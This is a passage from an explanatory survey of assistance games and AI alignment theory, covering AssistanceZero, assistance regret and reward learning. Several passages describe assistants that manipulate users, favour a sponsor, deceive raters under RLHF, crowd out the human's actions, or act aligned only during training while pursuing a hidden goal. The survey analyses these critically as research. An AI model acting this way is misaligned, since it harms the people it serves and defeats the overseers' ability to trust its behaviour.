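and it decides to talk her round. But successful manipulation leaves people content whether or not they would have minded beforehand, so her contentment is no evidence at all and p should have stayed at 40%.

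R must also distinguish manipulation from welcome influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she is energized she is glad of the nudges. They give her case the same numbers as Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want R to influence Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule based only on the rewards and how they change must treat the two cases the same way. A prior that penalized all influence would protect Bob, but it would also rule out trainers, teachers and therapists. The prior therefore has to specify which changes in a person are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is not obvious how to do this.

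R may not be able to learn this account from people along with the rest of θ. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true reward function covering all the selves they might become. If there is one, they see two ways to learn it, neither of which looks feasible. R could correct for every bias in what people say and do, or people could judge while fully informed, calm and impartial.

Finally, a richer θ protects only people who would mind being manipulated. If someone's θ gives no weight to being manipulated, optimal play permits R to manipulate them whenever this raises their reward. A standard for good assistants, of the kind Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, could forbid assistants from manipulating anyone. Adopting such a standard would mean giving up the idea that an assistant is aligned just by maximizing the reward of the person it serves. The people who negotiate the standard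 would still have to agree on what counts as manipulation.

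## Computing and building optimal assistants

Even if designers have decided which of Alice's wants should count, and have the right prior and human model, they still have to find R's best policy. This definition of alignment can guide engineers only if they can at least approximate that policy. The 2016 reduction replaces H and R with a single planner, which in a cooking game with ten recipes must choose from more than four million actions at every step.

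### One recipe at a time

Most of those four million actions differ only in the rule they give H, which assigns a move to each recipe. With four moves and ten recipes there are 4¹⁰ rules, or about a million. Malik and colleagues showed that the planner can skip nearly all of them because H knows θ.

Their algorithm works backward from the last step and evaluates plans for R. A plan σ consists of R's next action aᴿ and a further plan v(aᴴ) for each action H might take. Once R's plan is fixed, H can work out where each action would lead. The best action for an H who wants soup then doesn't depend on what an H who wants a sandwich would do, so the planner can find H's best action for each recipe separately. That takes 10 × 4 = 40 evaluations instead of a million. If s includes both the state of the kitchen and θ, the value of a plan is

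V(s; σ) = R(s) + γ × max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) × V(s′; v(aᴴ))

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

For example, suppose that in a two-step game, R prepares meat first, then copies H's first choice if it was bread or a tomato, and otherwise prepares nothing. H must then start with bread if it wants a sandwich and a tomato if it wants soup. The planner finds this with eight evaluations, without comparing all 16 rules. The shortcut wouldn't work in the assistive bandit, where H is still learning θ and can't tailor each action to it.

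Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. They compare the running times of the two methods in a game with two ingredients.

| Recipes | Original reduction | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, while the original had not finished after two hours. The number of possible plans for R still grows very quickly, so larger games need approximations. An approximate version of the new method handled seven ingredients.

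The same change lets the planner allow for human error. The planner replaces the maximum in the formula with an average over H's actions, weighted by how likely H is to take each one. Those probabilities can follow any rule based on the values of the actions, including the noisily rational one. In the two-step example, H must twice pick the right action out of four. A perfect H always gets the meal, but the plan works 96% of the time with β = 5 and only 17% with β = 1. A planner that assumed perfection would predict 100% in both cases. Allowing for error brings R closer to the actual-human standard, provided people err as the planner assumes.

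In simulations with four recipes, success depended more on how H behaved than on R's model of H. When H chose actions partly to inform R, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if H was only noisily rational. When H ignored R's need to learn, they succeeded about 70% of the time if H was rational and 41% if H was noisily rational. Designers control only R, and changing R's model of H moved the average success rate only between 66% and 77%.

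Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study with 12 people, most with technical backgrounds. Each person cooked with a "student" robot that expected teaching and an "observer" robot that did not, and knew which was which. The robots did about equally well with up to four recipes, but the student did better with five, and ten of the 12 people preferred it. Milli and Dragan's experiment with 60 people was less favourable to robots that expect teaching. The cooking task in the pilot lasted only two steps, which may have made teaching easier.

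### Building a house from an unseen blueprint

Malik and colleagues' exact algorithm keeps a separate value for every θ, which is impossible in the game that *AssistanceZero* studies. H and R build a house together in a version of Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks. θ is the finished house, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Only H sees the blueprint. Both players receive a reward of 1 each time either one correctly places or removes a block, and −1 for each mistake.

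No computer could store a probability for every possible house. R instead uses a neural network to predict, from what has happened so far, how likely each of ten block types is to belong at each of 1,100 positions, which gives 11,000 probabilities. These don't record how the blocks go together, such as whether the walls are probably all wood or all stone. But they are enough to calculate the expected reward from placing a particular block, because the reward adds up block by block.

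The researchers fixed a model of the human and looked for R's best response to it, rather than for an optimal pair of policies. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of R's guesses about the house were wrong and lost reward, so R learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding R only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because R might then gain by keeping H from placing blocks so that R could place them itself.

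The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. The rules of chess determine where each move leads, but in the building game the result also depends on what H does next and on the hidden house, so the network predicts both and the search uses its predictions. The table gives averages for R playing with a simulated human on 1,000 houses that R had not seen in training.

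| Assistant | House completed | Blocks H placed or broke | Share of the house R built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

These results depend on the human model, and the researchers compared eight. Two were trained to maximize reward, and one of these approximated the noisily rational human. They completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Models trained to imitate recordings of five people predicted human actions much better but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with search. It completed 26% of a house in three minutes and 91% in 20 minutes, close to people's 25% and 95%. The reward-maximizing models produced the worst assistants, so the noisily rational human assumed in most of the theory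 was a poor basis for training assistants in this game.

Using the chosen human model, the researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that resemble the training of language models. One learned to predict the human's next action, as code-completion tools do. The other had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human helper. A simulated human needed 245 actions when building alone, 240 and 241 with these two assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero. The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, because a rater could hardly judge whether one step to the left was better than one step up.

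Sixteen real people then built houses alone and with each of three helpers. They rated the imitating assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Nobody programmed this response, but the theory predicts it for a robot that is uncertain about θ.

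This is good evidence that a robot can play an assistance game usefully without listing every possible value of θ. But the researchers assigned the houses, so they knew that the reward formula was right and that H's goal was a particular arrangement of blocks. Most of the problems with wrong priors therefore could not arise. Nobody can compute the optimal policy for this game either, so it is unclear how far AssistanceZero falls short of it.

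*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) instead trained the assistant together with a simulated human, in a much smaller game about collecting the right kind of object. By the end of training, the assistant's actions earned nearly all of the reward. Training both players is closer to the joint standard and has the same weakness. Like the users of the two unlabelled buttons, the pair may settle on a code that real people don't use.

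### Regret as a degree of alignment

All three standards require the maximum expected reward, so an assistant that falls even slightly short is no more aligned than one that does nothing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* offers a graded measure, called assistance regret, for a game that H and R play for T rounds:

α × max over (πᴴ, πᴿ) of Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ rₜ

The first sum is the total that a fixed pair of policies would have earned, and taking the maximum gives the total for the best pair in hindsight, given every θ that came up. The second sum is what H and R actually earned. With α = 1, regret is how much less they earned than the best pair would have. In the kitchen with two buttons, the best pair gets 30 drinks right in 30 mornings, so players who get 29 right have a regret of 1.

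Finding the best pair directly is impractical in large games. Even with ten values of θ and four actions for each player, there are 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, pairs of policies. The paper gives efficient algorithms for H and R that reach a weaker target, a fraction α = 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair would earn. Their regret against this target grows more slowly than T, so in the long run they earn on average at least that fraction.

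The 63% figure is easiest to derive when R has k identical buttons and the designer chooses which dish each one orders. H will press whichever button brings the best available dish. Adding a coffee improves a menu less if the menu already has one, and this pattern of diminishing returns is called submodularity. If the designer fills the buttons one at a time, always adding the dish that helps most, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best menu. The final gap is then at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best menu's value. This fraction is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, so the designer's menu is worth at least about 63% of the best one. In the full game the buttons may differ in value, so the paper uses a more elaborate method to reach the same figure.

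The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms could solve every problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists doubt this. This limit applies to the hardest games, and many others may be much easier.

A guarantee of 63% can be weak. In the two-button kitchen, a robot that ignores the buttons gets 50%. The percentage also depends on where the reward scale puts zero. If the wrong drink were worth 0.7 and the right one 1, a robot that made the wrong drink every morning would meet the guarantee.

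The algorithms differ in how quickly they approach the target. H's algorithm changes its policy about √T times. A learner that must track p changes over T rounds loses about √(p × T) in total, so with p = √T the loss is about T^(3/4). If H and R agree on a code beforehand, H can use it to announce each new policy, and the total loss falls to about T^(1/2). After 10,000 rounds, or 27 years at one drink a day, the average loss per round is 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it, leaving out constants and logarithms.

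R's part is realistic in that R only needs to know its own actions and see H's actions and the rewards. H's part is much less realistic, because H has to run an algorithm that plans for both players and then follow its own half of the plan. We can therefore infer little from the guarantee about how well R would perform with ordinary people. The paper also proves that learning has fundamental limits if θ can depend on earlier rounds, as it does when an assistant talks Alice into a burger.

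Measuring alignment by degree does solve one problem with the earlier standards. A tolerance for small shortfalls could not distinguish a robot that made an arithmetic error from one that served tea to please a sponsor, but regret can distinguish them over time. If the sponsored robot gives up 0.08 every morning, its regret with α = 1 is 800 after 10,000 mornings. A robot that is still learning but whose regret grows like √T has a regret of about 100.

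The efficient algorithms lose much of this advantage, because an assistant can meet a 63% target while losing up to 37% of the reward to a sponsor. Regret is also a poor measure of rare disasters. The paper assumes the reward in each round is between 0 and 1. If that scale must include a disaster a thousand times worse than the wrong drink, a regret of 100 could mean 100 disasters. Finally, calculating regret requires knowing θ in every round. Designers know θ in a simulation, but with real people only H knows it.

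### Learning first and acting later

Many systems that learn what people want first learn a reward function and then act to maximize it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues compare this with an assistance game, in which learning and acting are part of the same plan.

In one of their examples, R has to bake Alice an apple, blueberry or cherry pie, but she is at the office and R can't ask her which she wants. All three pies have the same crust. Suppose the right pie is worth 1 if it is ready on time and 0.6 if late, the wrong pie is worth nothing, and Alice is equally likely to want each filling.

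| R's plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Guess the filling and bake now | 0.33 |
| Wait for Alice, ask her, then start | 0.6 |
| Make the crust, ask Alice when she gets home, then add the filling | 1 |

A robot that finishes learning before it acts can't follow the third plan. Shah and colleagues prove that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game in which all communication happens before R acts. An assistant has every option a reward learner has, and more, so the best assistant does at least as well as the best reward learner with the same prior and human model.

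Planning and learning together also helps R choose its questions. A robot that only tries to learn θ might ask Alice what colour she would paint her house. Her answer would be informative about θ, but a robot that also plans ahead has no reason to ask until it expects to paint the house. It can also keep learning from what she does while it works.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training language models to be assistants, has two phases of this kind. People compare responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *AssistanceZero* argues that this method rewards deception, because raters can be fooled, and discourages clarifying questions, because raters judge one response at a time. The kitchen robot illustrates the problem with clarifying questions. Over a whole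 morning, asking about the drink is worth 1.8 and guessing tea is worth 1.7. But if a rater scored only the robot's first response by its immediate reward, tea would score 1.7 and the question would score −0.2, because it serves no drink and annoys the person.

Shah's distinction between how designers train a system and what the trained system does makes the contrast less sharp. If raters like clarifying questions, training on their feedback can produce a model that asks such questions. That model could behave like a player in an assistance game even though nobody trained it as one.

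*AssistanceZero* sketches how to train a language model in an assistance game directly. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the human, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would earn nothing by fooling the simulated human unless it also fooled the judge. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the human can't see, so the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs the human hadn't noticed. This proposal still relies on a human model, supplied by the language model that plays the human, and a prior, supplied by the choice of tasks. Errors in the judge would act like errors in the reward function.

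Ma and colleagues' open-universe system already treats conversation as an assistance game, but assistance games have had little influence on mainstream training. Lawrence Chan looks back on his work on the assistive bandit in *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. He writes that by 2022 the default was the two-phase method, which has no human acting alongside the AI and makes no allowance for people's uncertainty about what they want. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory.

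### Priors inside trained networks

The kitchen robot's designers could type "30% coffee" into its program. Nobody can do this with a large neural network, which learns by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its outputs score well. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, this process has no natural place to insert uncertainty about what people want. Nobody knows how to write a concept of their choice into a trained network, whether that concept is uncertainty or something else.

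Stuart Russell replied that this is true only of systems based on deep learning. Future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program, either because the combination works better or because designers choose it for safety. He pointed out that AlphaZero is partly an old-fashioned program that searches a tree of moves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky granted that people can train some powerful systems to pursue simple goals in artificial environments. But he doubted that this would carry over to general intelligence or to goals in the outside world. For example, designers can reward a system for what a webcam shows, but they don't know how to give it a goal about the actual paperclips in front of the camera.

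*AssistanceZero* gives some support to Russell's reply, because its assistant combines a trained network with a programmed search, and its belief about the house is explicit enough for a researcher to read. It doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's second doubt, because a house in Minecraft is a list of blocks that the program can check exactly. A written description of a task is closer to what people want, but using one makes R's goal depend on how another trained network interprets it.

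Designers can also supply a prior indirectly, through the examples they use in training. If 30% of the simulated people in training prefer coffee, a network that learns to serve them well will act as though it had a 30% prior that a person prefers coffee. Chan used this method in the assistive bandit, where R would otherwise have had to track its beliefs about H's beliefs. He trained a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. A conventional planner that ran for hours confirmed that the network's policies were optimal in some of the test games.

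*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that needs no prior over rewards. The assistant tries to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much their actions can affect what happens later. In the kitchen, it might keep both tins within reach. This protects the person from a wrong guess about θ, but the assistant no longer aims to maximize their reward. Without an estimate of θ, for example, the robot has no reason to have coffee ready when a coffee lover comes downstairs.

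Shah thinks assistance games are a good framework but gives a reason for not working on them that also applies to priors supplied through training. Training tests what a network does on particular inputs, and many different programs would pass the same tests. Some would track what people might want and revise their beliefs, as an optimal assistant does, but others would only look the same during training. The kitchen robot whose goal is to sell coffee would pass if nobody handed it the shopping list in training.
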